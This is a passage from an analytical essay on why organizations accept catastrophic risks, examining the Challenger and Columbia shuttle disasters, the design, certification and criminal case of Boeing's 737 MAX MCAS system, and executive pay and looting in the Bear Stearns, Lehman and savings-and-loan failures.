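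Feynman's numbers fit poorly with Vaughan's account, because people who agreed that the risk was acceptable apparently disagreed a thousandfold about its size. If the booster engineers thought that 1 flight in 100 would end in disaster, they had already approved flights with a combined 21% chance of losing a crew. They may have accepted that danger as part of spaceflight, as test pilots do. If so, some engineers had been knowingly accepting a serious risk, while their managers barely believed it existed.

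### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley tested whether a lucky escape makes people bolder. They first asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which luck had saved the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

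In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. They all saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley told only one group about earlier near misses, and that group was more willing to take the risk. People who knew of near misses felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This weakens the case that they were learning sensibly from the near misses, even though every safe outcome is some evidence of safety.

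These judgements are about imaginary projects, so they cannot show how much near misses influenced anyone at NASA. They do suggest that an organization with an ordinary culture can mistake luck for safety. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) quotes a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and are more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. NASA's reviewers could have seen an eroded O-ring either way, but they mostly saw it as a disaster that did not happen.

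### Power and blame

The sociologist Charles Perrow, known for his theory that accidents are unavoidable in some complex technologies, thought Vaughan had emphasized culture when she should have emphasized power. He argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that managers wanted a launch and used their authority to get it. The night before the launch fits his description well. Thiokol depended on NASA for its contract, NASA's officials made their displeasure clear, and four executives overruled the engineers who knew the joint best.

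Vaughan included power in her explanation, but mainly the power of politicians and NASA's leaders. In her account, the White House and Congress cut NASA's budget, NASA's leaders promised more flights to keep their funding, and the people working on the boosters absorbed those priorities. She also noted that 15 working engineers took part in the call and that the commission took public testimony only from the seven who opposed the launch. However, Boisjoly told the commission that no engineer in the room with him had spoken in favour of launching.

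Perrow explains the final night better, and Vaughan the years before it. But Perrow's emphasis on power only explains whose judgement prevailed, not whether those people thought they were gambling with the crew's lives. Mason told the commission that tests had reassured the executives, since a ring had still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it.

Allinson objected on moral grounds that Vaughan had turned people who made choices into cogs in a machine, and that on her reasoning nobody should have been convicted at Nuremberg. Even if no rule required the middle managers to report the argument, they could have telephoned senior officials, who testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about it. Nobody told the crew about the faulty seals either. Allinson's claim that NASA had picked the riskiest design on offer was weaker. NASA's evaluators did rank Thiokol last of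 four bidders for design and development, and chose it largely on cost, but the commission recorded that they had praised the double-ring joint for improving reliability.

Boisjoly made a similar complaint after reading Vaughan's draft: "You make us sound like puppets." Vaughan generally answered questions of blame by saying that the causes lay in the system, so replacing the managers would only have exposed their successors to the same pressures. That may be right about preventing accidents, but it does not excuse the individuals, because people who are wrong for understandable reasons can still have a duty to pass on a warning.

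### Columbia

In her 1996 book on *Challenger*, Vaughan warned that NASA was again short of money and that few of its leaders had lived through the accident. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. During the launch a piece of foam insulation had fallen off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing.

The loss of *Columbia* followed a very similar pattern to that of *Challenger*. The shuttle's designers had not allowed for foam hitting the craft, yet the accident board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had pictures. Because all those shuttles had returned, managers had come to treat the foam mainly as a repair job between flights. While *Columbia* was in orbit, managers turned down engineers' requests for images of the wing. As in 1986, engineers had to show that the shuttle was in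 danger before they could get the evidence they needed.

The 2003 *Columbia* accident supports Vaughan's claim that the problem would outlast the people involved, but it is not an independent test. Both accidents happened at the same agency, with the same type of craft and under similar budget pressure. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the board's report echoed the findings on *Challenger*, but the board had also brought in Vaughan. Perrow could cite the refused images as another use of authority. The managers of 2003 also had less excuse, because NASA had already lost a crew to a fault it had come to accept, and Vaughan's book had been in print for seven years.

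## The Boeing 737 MAX: competition with Airbus and the design of MCAS

NASA's engineers had several years of damaged O-rings to study before the *Challenger* disaster, but Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had been carrying passengers for only 17 months before the first of two fatal crashes. On 29 October 2018, one crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

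The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air-safety regulator.

### The race with Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, announced the A320neo, a version of its existing short-haul airliner with new engines, and promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing was not alarmed at first. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its airliner business, told employees that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing would probably bring out a completely new small aircraft around the end of the decade.

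That spring, according to newspaper reporting that the committee cites, the head of American Airlines phoned Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July it ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them A320neos, and committed to 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched the 737 MAX the next month.

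The industry analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated at the time that a new aircraft would cost Boeing about $10 billion, while putting new engines on the 737 would cost $3 billion. Changing the engines was also faster, and Boeing was already losing a lot of money on its other big project, the 787.

Competition clearly explains why Boeing chose to update the 737, but it explains the crashes less well. Airbus had also put new engines on an old design, without similar accidents. A new aircraft would not necessarily have been safer either. The 787 was a new design, and the FAA grounded it in January 2013 after two battery incidents. Investigators blamed flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and poor FAA oversight, much as the committee later did with the MAX.

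### The price of simulator training

Boeing promised airlines that pilots who already flew the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a computer course, without time in a flight simulator. In December 2011 it agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 on firm order and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

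That was small next to what Boeing expected to earn. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing's profit at $12 million to $15 million per MAX, and Boeing had more than 3,600 orders when the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. At $12 million each, the profit on those orders would be about $43 billion. The bigger danger was that the MAX would be less attractive to other airlines if they had to find simulators and take pilots off work to train. In 2015 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, warned that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers.

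The training promise affected the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading that pilots could check against the sensors, as on the 787. Managers refused, partly because of the cost and partly because the change might have led to simulator training. Boeing advertised the promise in 2014, two years before the FAA ruled on it. When the FAA agreed, it estimated the computer course would take about two hours. Forkner later talked at least one airline out of using simulators and boasted to a colleague, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$."

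Like Ford's 1971 review, the Southwest contract included a figure only for the gain, B, and no estimate of what might happen to pilots who missed the training.

### What MCAS was for

In the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and crews lifted luggage in by hand, Boeing designed the original 737 to sit low. The engines on the version before the MAX hung only 17 inches above the ground, leaving no room for bigger ones in the same place. Boeing mounted the MAX's engines further forward and higher up, and lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches.

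The engines' new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the nose was already high, engine thrust tended to push it higher. This increased the risk of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back in a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires manufacturers to test. The rules require the force to change smoothly.

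Engineers first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem. They then added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack became too high, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. It would do the same in level flight if a sensor gave a falsely high reading.

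### How MCAS became dangerous

Boeing relied on pilots to correct any malfunction quickly. The FAA assumes in its guidance that they will respond within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic". At least four of the Boeing employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf, known as authorized representatives, knew about this test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had not been required to share the result.

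The committee noted that the ten-second finding appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and inferred that Boeing was keenly aware of the finding's importance. The evidence doesn't establish that, because the six documents are successive revisions of a single one, and engineers may have copied the line from each version into the next.

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They noted in the minutes that presenting it as new might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative approved the plan. This is among the clearest evidence of a commercial motive, but in 2013 MCAS still activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres.

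The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS took its reading from only one. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it was inoperable on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned a fix for 2020, and did not tell the airlines until after the first crash.

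On 30 March 2016 the head of the MAX programme, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a much stronger MCAS. Boeing needed the system to work at low speed too, to meet the FAA's rules on stalls, so each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Teal later told the committee that he had relied on his engineers, and that when he approved the change he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the 2012 test had gone so badly.

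Within hours Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish that anyone had coordinated the redesign and the request, though the timing looks damning. Forkner may not have known about the redesign when he made the request. In November 2016 he told a colleague in an instant message that he had just learned MCAS worked at low speed and so had unknowingly misled regulators, but he did not correct what he had told them.

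Boeing had one more chance to catch the problem in June 2016, when MCAS worked against a pilot's adjustments on a test flight. An authorized representative raised the danger of false sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot who kept counteracting MCAS could gradually end up with the tail badly out of position, as happened in both crashes.

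Between them, Boeing's employees knew nearly everything needed to predict the accidents. A prosecutor could call this collective knowledge, as in the Bank of New England case. But the committee did not identify anyone who had combined these facts before October 2018, and the man who approved the stronger system said he did not know three of the most important ones.

### The months between the crashes

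After the Indonesian crash, Boeing and the FAA could no longer treat the danger as hypothetical. The aircraft had survived the same fault the day before, when a third pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut the electric power that moved the stabilizer. The captain left this out of the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it. MCAS activated more than 20 times on their flight.

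Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions within ten days, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The committee said that by doing so, the FAA gambled with the public's safety.

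The estimate looks less alarming over a few months. Suppose that 3,600 aircraft, roughly the number on order in 2017, each flew for 30 years. Fifteen crashes would then be one per 7,200 aircraft-years. If 300 aircraft were in service between the two crashes, they would have flown about 110 aircraft-years, which gives roughly a 1.5% chance of another crash in that time. Officials who believed the estimate could have thought that Boeing would fix the problem before it killed anyone else, although the risk would still have been very high for a modern airliner.

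There was also good reason to distrust the estimate. Assuming deliveries rose steadily to about 200 aircraft, the MAX had flown only about 140 aircraft-years before the first crash. One crash is too few to establish a rate, but by the FAA's figure even one in that time was very unlikely. An expert panel from the National Academies later criticized the FAA's method, and The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes how the method turned subjective judgements into precise-looking numbers.

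Boeing's managers had less excuse than the FAA's, since they could consult their own test results. In December 2018 they admitted to the FAA that they had not repeated the failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. In January 2019 Boeing still defended its decision to remove MCAS from the manual, and proposed that pilots need only read about the system. On 1 March, nine days before the second crash, the FAA warned that reading alone might not be enough.

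Even then the FAA waited three days to ground the MAX, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. The Oregon television station KTVZ reported that, during the wait, an FAA engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk at 13 times the agency's standard. According to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*, the engineers' work suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, compared with the less than 1% implied by the December estimate. Managers did not review the new figure because it lacked detailed flight data.

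An amoral calculator at Boeing could have reached opposite conclusions from these two probabilities. Boeing later put the cost of the MAX crisis at nearly $19 billion. A 1.5% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $285 million, or the profit on about two dozen aircraft, fewer than Boeing was delivering each month. At 25%, the expected loss is $4.75 billion, or the profit on more than 300 aircraft. But a voluntary grounding would only have delayed most of Boeing's profits, so even at 1.5%, continuing to fly was not clearly the more profitable choice. No one has produced evidence that Boeing's managers did this calculation.

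### Boeing's defence and the committee's critics

Boeing maintained that it had followed the FAA's rules, and the FAA largely agreed. In February 2019, FAA staff completed a draft review, the first in which the agency had full information about how MCAS worked, and found no violations. The committee accepted that some failures to share information had broken no rule, but concluded that the rules were inadequate because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. The Transportation Department's inspector general was more critical of Boeing, finding that it had not submitted certification documents on the stronger MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

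Boeing had also assumed that pilots could deal with a false activation by using an existing emergency procedure. The Indonesian aircraft's last safe flight gives this some support, although it took a third pilot to spot the problem. The Ethiopian crew, who flew after Boeing had issued its instructions, cut the power to the stabilizer but could not turn it back by hand, and switched the power on again.

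Republicans on the House committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Two of their senior members had earlier taken a milder view in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), saying that the FAA had followed its process but had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to reconsider. The dispute is mostly about how much blame the FAA deserves, and does little to challenge the evidence about who at Boeing knew what. The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Republican Roger Wicker, also found fault. Its investigators concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was reviewing the repaired aircraft.

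Other critics blamed the airlines. Lion Air, which operated the Indonesian flight, had a poor safety record, and the European Union banned it from 2007 to 2016. But the flight's captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours, and Ethiopian Airlines had a good reputation for training.

### Why Boeing went ahead

Amoral calculation fits Boeing's handling of training better than its design of MCAS. Employees knew what a simulator requirement would cost, hid or played down things that might lead to one, and congratulated each other when they avoided it. They traded safety for money at least in the sense that they resisted training without seriously asking whether pilots needed it.

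The cognitive explanation fits the design better. Engineers believed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and correct it within seconds, and they kept believing this after a test pilot failed to do so. Without that assumption, it would have been hard to justify relying on one sensor or leaving MCAS out of the manual. Boeing could have cheaply changed the software to compare both sensors, as it later did. A manager who foresaw two crashes would have had no financial reason to refuse that change, unless he thought it would lead to simulator training.

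Boeing's culture helps to explain why nobody corrected the mistake. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits the case much better than normalization of deviance, because the MAX had no long history of faults that engineers gradually came to accept. Test pilots, engineers and the staff who dealt with the FAA each knew only some of the facts, and Teal approved the work of engineers who did not report to him.

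Employees also said Boeing's priorities changed after it merged with McDonnell Douglas, another manufacturer, in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant Boeing to run "like a business rather than a great engineering firm". On the MAX, managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room and cut 2,000 hours from testing of the aircraft's electronics. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure. As with NASA, though, such pressure does not show that anyone saw the problem and ignored it.

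### The cost and the criminal case

By January 2020 the cost had already reached $19 billion, well over twice the $7 billion that Boeing had apparently saved by not designing a new aircraft, and the FAA did not let the MAX fly again until late that year. Damages to the families were a smaller part of the cost. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports one jury's award for a passenger on the Ethiopian flight. If Boeing had paid $29 million for each of the 346 people killed, the total would have been about $10 billion.

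In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors said that senior managers did not facilitate the deception. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms. Forkner was the only person they put on trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The victims' families thought the settlement was too lenient.

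In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors agreed to drop the case if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that the deal let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that O'Connor said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse.

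The families appealed and lost. On 31 March, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing had broken it, and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court, which had told them in 2023 that their challenge was too early, now told them it was too late. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). By September, a $444.5 million fund for the families, part of the deal, was about to start making payments (Ryan, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, 2026). The fund amounts to about $1.3 million for each person killed.

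### Whether anyone saw a threat to Boeing

The clearest warning from inside Boeing came in June 2018 from Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX. Worried about shoddy work by overstretched staff, he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Pierson later testified that when he said the military would stop production over such problems, the programme head replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Pierson's warning was not about MCAS, and he feared for passengers more than for the company.

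People at Boeing saw Airbus as the main threat to the company. McNerney faced the loss of a major customer, and Forkner feared that simulator training would drive others away. This resembles March and Shapira's account of managers who concentrate on a target and take risks to reach it. Investors saw no great danger either. Boeing's shares rose from $383 shortly before the first crash to $440 shortly before the second, when the company was worth roughly $250 billion. The loss (L) of $19 billion was less than a tenth of that value (W).

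However, Boeing had made itself less able to absorb a loss. According to the economist William Lazonick, whose figures the committee cites, it spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, more than three times the MAX bill. When the pandemic stopped most air travel in 2020, Boeing's best-selling aircraft was still grounded, and by May the company's shares had fallen to $133. The crashes and the pandemic together threatened Boeing far more than the crashes had alone. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had already lost his job, but he was wealthy when he left.

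Boeing's importance probably helped it with the FAA, where managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including over lightning protection on the 787. The same influence may have made the crashes more likely, because it removed a check that could have protected Boeing from its own mistakes. There is weaker evidence that Boeing's importance helped it in the criminal case. The government had a reason to avoid a conviction, which could have complicated Boeing's military contracts, but prosecutors often make similar deals with less important companies.

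Boeing's position in the market may have protected it more. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, and Airbus had years of orders to fill, so most airlines that were angry with Boeing could not get planes elsewhere soon. In March 2020 Boeing asked for at least $60 billion in public and private support for the American aerospace industry. It then borrowed $25 billion from bond investors and took no federal rescue loan. Some of those investors may have lent because they expected the government to help if Boeing could not repay them. None of the evidence shows that Boeing's managers were counting on such a rescue when they designed the MAX.

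## Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers: executives' pay and their firms' survival

When Boeing replaced Dennis Muilenburg as chief executive in December 2019, he left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. He got no severance pay and would have been richer if the 737 MAX crashes had not happened, but he was financially secure, while Boeing soon had to borrow heavily.

An executive's incentives depend on what he gains if a gamble succeeds and what he loses if the firm fails. Money he keeps in either case doesn't change which choice pays him better, so its size is a poor guide to his incentives.

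### A gamble that suits only the executive

Suppose that an executive can take a gamble every year. With 95% probability it succeeds and he earns a $20 million bonus. Otherwise it destroys the firm, along with his $100 million of unsold shares. He expects to gain

0.95 × $20 million − 0.05 × $100 million = $14 million

The shareholders gain $200 million if the gamble succeeds and lose a firm worth $10 billion if it fails, so they expect to gain

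0.95 × $200 million − 0.05 × $10 billion = −$310 million

Limited liability is not the problem here, since the gamble is bad for the owners even if they never pay for anyone else's losses. If b is what a person gains from success and s is what he loses if the firm fails, the gamble pays him whenever the probability of failure is below

b / (b + s)

The executive breaks even when the chance of failure is 20/120, or about 17%. The shareholders break even at 200/10,200, or about 2%. Any risk between 2% and 17% therefore benefits him, on average, and hurts them. If the chance of failure is 5% a year, the firm has a 77% chance of lasting five years, by which time he will have collected $100 million in bonuses, as much as he stands to lose. The chance that it will fail within ten years is 40%.

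Shareholders who understood this would try to stop him. Bhagat and Bolton, in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, explain how he could get away with it. They imagine a trading strategy with six equally likely results each year. Five bring in $500 million and the sixth loses $5 billion, so the bank loses about $417 million a year on average. Investors have been led to think that the worst result is a loss of only $1 billion, so to them the strategy seems to earn an average of $250 million a year. The share price rises, and the chief executive sells many of his shares before the bad year arrives. This works only if he knows the odds better than the market does, and much of the argument about the 2008 financial crisis is over whether bank executives did.

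### What the top executives took out

Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were New York investment banks that dealt heavily in mortgage debt, mostly with borrowed money. As the American housing market collapsed, Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan Chase in an emergency deal in March 2008. Lehman filed for bankruptcy that September and set off a worldwide panic. James Cayne, who had run Bear Stearns until January 2008, got $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak a year earlier. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, held shares that had been worth $931 million at their peak and became worthless.

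Many commentators concluded that the two men could not have seen the danger, because nobody would knowingly bring such losses on himself. The New York Times columnist Floyd Norris cited Fuld's losses in arguing that Wall Street pay had not caused the crisis.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, objected that this argument looks only at the end of the story. They took the five top executives that each firm named in 2007 and traced their bonuses and share dealings back to 2000, using reports that companies and their executives must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When a firm had not disclosed a bonus, they counted it as zero. When two records of a share sale disagreed, they used the lower figure. In January 2009 dollars, they found:

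| | Bear Stearns, $ million | Lehman, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Share sales, after the cost of buying shares | 1,106 | 850 |
| Holdings left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of holdings around the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Gain over the period | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who kept their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money. The executives did much better because they sold shares every year, and neither firm made them return any bonuses. In *Paid to Fail*, a short article about the study, Bebchuk and colleagues put the total from bonuses and share sales at roughly $250 million per executive.

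Individual executives' gains differed widely from the averages. Cayne received $388 million, but his shares had been worth $360 million at the start, so he gained only about $28 million in nine years. He kept twice as many shares as he sold. Nearly all of the Bear Stearns team's gain went to the other four executives. At Lehman, Fuld gained about $222 million.

Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the executives' pay rewarded short-term results, which gave them a reason to accept too high a chance of disaster at some uncertain date. They do not claim that the executives saw the collapse coming, since executives who had would have sold all their shares in 2007. The bankruptcy court's examiner found that Lehman's executives had deliberately chosen to take more risk and borrow more. But as Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge, an incentive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. Executives who saw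 no danger would have made the same choices under any pay scheme.

These executives would have earned a great deal at a cautious bank too, so not all of their gains over the nine years came from taking risks. Cayne's largest bonus in the period was $17.9 million, for 2006. His shares were worth $963 million, so that bonus would have justified at most a 2% chance of ruin, about the same limit as for the shareholders in the example. The rising share price was a bigger temptation, since Bear Stearns's shares gained about 37% that year. But the other shareholders gained from that as well, so Cayne's interests conflicted with theirs only if investors had missed the danger.

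### Whether bank chiefs with more at stake did better

If badly designed pay caused the losses, the banks whose chief executives had the most to lose should have come through the crisis best. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested this on 95 large American banks. It compared how many dollars each chief executive would gain from a 1% rise in his bank's shares, measured at the end of 2006, with the shares' performance between July 2007 and December 2008.

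Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower. Large cash bonuses and share options, which many people blamed for the crisis, had no clear link to returns once Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for differences such as bank size.

The chief executives didn't avoid losses either. More than three-quarters reported no sales from their existing shareholdings in 2007 and 2008. The chiefs lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. Executives can also protect themselves by buying contracts that pay out if the share price falls, but Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no such contracts in the chiefs' official filings. They concluded that the chiefs had probably taken risks they believed were good for shareholders.

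When Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured executives' stakes as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars, the link between stakes and share returns was not statistically significant. The result therefore does not show that large stakes made banks reckless, and it is safer to conclude only that they did not protect the banks.

What is good for a bank's shareholders may be bad for its survival. Limited liability, which caps shareholders' losses, matters more for banks than for most firms, because banks run mostly on borrowed money and the government insures their deposits. A chief executive who faithfully serves shareholders may therefore take more risk than one who mainly wants to keep his job.

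Bhagat and Bolton replied that Fahlenbrach and Stulz had started the clock too late. They studied the chief executives of 14 of the largest financial firms, including Bear Stearns and Lehman. They added up each chief's salary, bonuses and net share sales, and subtracted what he lost on his remaining shares in 2008. Over the whole period, the chiefs came out ahead at 10 of the 14 firms. But the total for the group depends heavily on the starting year:

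| Period | Taken out, $ million | Lost in 2008, $ million | Difference, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2008 | 2,662 | 2,013 | +649 |
| 2002–2008 | 2,065 | 2,013 | +52 |
| 2004–2008 | 1,601 | 2,013 | −412 |

Bhagat and Bolton defend the early start by pointing out that banks began issuing many more securities backed by risky mortgages around 2000. But money from a share sale in 2001 can hardly have been a reward for mortgages the bank bought in 2005. Without Lehman, the last figure would be slightly positive.

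Whether Fuld gained or lost money depends on the benchmark. Bhagat and Bolton calculate that he lost $311 million, while Bebchuk and colleagues calculate that he gained $222 million. They roughly agree on how much he took out, but Bhagat and Bolton subtract the $796 million he lost in 2008, and Bebchuk and colleagues subtract the $301 million his holdings were worth in 2000. Both calculations are correct, since Fuld ended the period richer than he began it but lost more in 2008 than he had taken out in all the years before.

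Bhagat and Bolton's comparison with other banks is better evidence. Between 2000 and 2008, the typical chief executive of the 14 large firms made net share sales equal to about 60% of his starting holdings. At 37 banks that took no money from the government's main rescue fund, the figure was 4%. The chiefs of the riskier firms may have known that they should cash in, but the two groups would probably have differed even if all the firms had been safe. Large firms pay their chiefs far more in shares, and anyone with most of his wealth in one company has a good reason to sell some of his stake.

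### What insiders did with their own homes

Executives may keep shares out of loyalty or for fear of alarming investors, but investors don't watch their house purchases in the same way. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used property records to test whether people who worked with mortgage securities had expected house prices to crash.

The researchers picked 400 people from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in January 2006, mostly middle managers at banks, mortgage lenders and investment firms. For comparison, they chose 400 financial analysts who covered companies outside housebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in property. Anyone who foresaw a crash could have sold a home between 2004 and 2006, or at least put off buying a second one.

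The mortgage specialists did neither. In 2005 they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of about 12 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers, though the gap with the lawyers could be due to chance. They were especially eager to buy in Southern California, where the bubble was larger than in New York. Cheng and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2010, after adjusting for age, the specialists' return on housing was 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts', and that more than half of this gap came from when and where they had bought and sold.

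Specialists who worked for firms that issued mortgage securities did worse than those who worked for investors. Specialists at the firms whose shares fell furthest, such as Lehman, also did worse than those at the strongest firms. We would expect the opposite if insiders had known that they were selling bad securities in a market that was bound to collapse.

Higher income explains some of the buying. The average income of specialists who bought homes was 37% higher in 2004–2006 than in 2000–2003, while the analysts' rose by only 16%. But people who expect a crash have little reason to buy a second home just because they can afford one. The specialists also sold many of these homes in 2007–2009, which suggests that they had expected their high pay to last.

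Cheng and colleagues could not see the specialists' other investments, so some may have bet against housing elsewhere. The specialists also weren't borrowers in the market for the riskiest mortgages, known as subprime, so their own homes are little evidence of what they thought of that market. Emails from later lawsuits show that some people who put mortgage securities together privately called them garbage. This is compatible with the study's findings, because a trader could know that a particular bundle of loans was bad, and mislead the customer who bought it, without expecting house prices to fall across the whole country. He probably needed to expect a nationwide fall as well to see that his own employer might fail.

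The study is strong evidence against amoral calculation among middle managers, at least about the housing crash as a whole. It covers few if any of the people who ran the banks, but they relied on specialists like these to price the securities. Pay could still have mattered because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, bad incentives can distort beliefs. Someone who earns a large bonus from mortgages has a strong motive to persuade himself that house prices will hold up. Merck's scientists faced a similar temptation to believe the naproxen explanation.

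### Owners who profit from bankruptcy

The people in charge sometimes do better if the firm fails. *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) examines several financial crises of the 1980s, including the collapse of many American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and made property loans. The government insured the deposits, so savers had little reason to care how a thrift used their money.

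Akerlof and Romer compare what the thrift is worth (V) with the most its owner can pay himself before regulators stop him (M). He does best by running the thrift well if M is less than V, and by taking M and leaving the government with the debts if M is greater than V. Without the government's guarantee and limited liability, taking money out early would gain him nothing, because the thrift would have to borrow to replace it and he would bear the cost later.

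Suppose a thrift is worth $5 million, but bad accounting rules let its owner take $8 million. If he does, the government has to cover the $3 million difference. He can take $12 million if the thrift makes a loan that shows a profit on paper this year but will eventually lose $50 million. He is then $7 million better off than if he had been honest, and the government loses $57 million. The size of the loss doesn't matter to him as long as it comes after he has been paid.

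Akerlof and Romer distinguish looting from gambling. A gambler wants his loans to succeed, so he checks his borrowers. Many thrifts did not keep proper records of their loans or even ask borrowers to fill in an application. Some owners took money out through deals between related companies. In 1988 the Southmark Corporation gave its own thrift, San Jacinto Savings and Loan, a group of companies in exchange for property. An investment bank had valued the companies at $140.6 million, but by 1990 it was clear that they were worth less than nothing.

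Looting comes closer than any other case so far to knowingly destroying an organization for money. It doesn't fit Bear Stearns or Lehman, because their chief executives each still held shares that had been worth more than $900 million. The worst looting came after a rule change allowed one person or company to own a whole thrift. Where ownership was widely spread, managers' concern for their own jobs and reputations mostly kept them from looting, even though it would have made the owners more money.

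### Silicon Valley Bank

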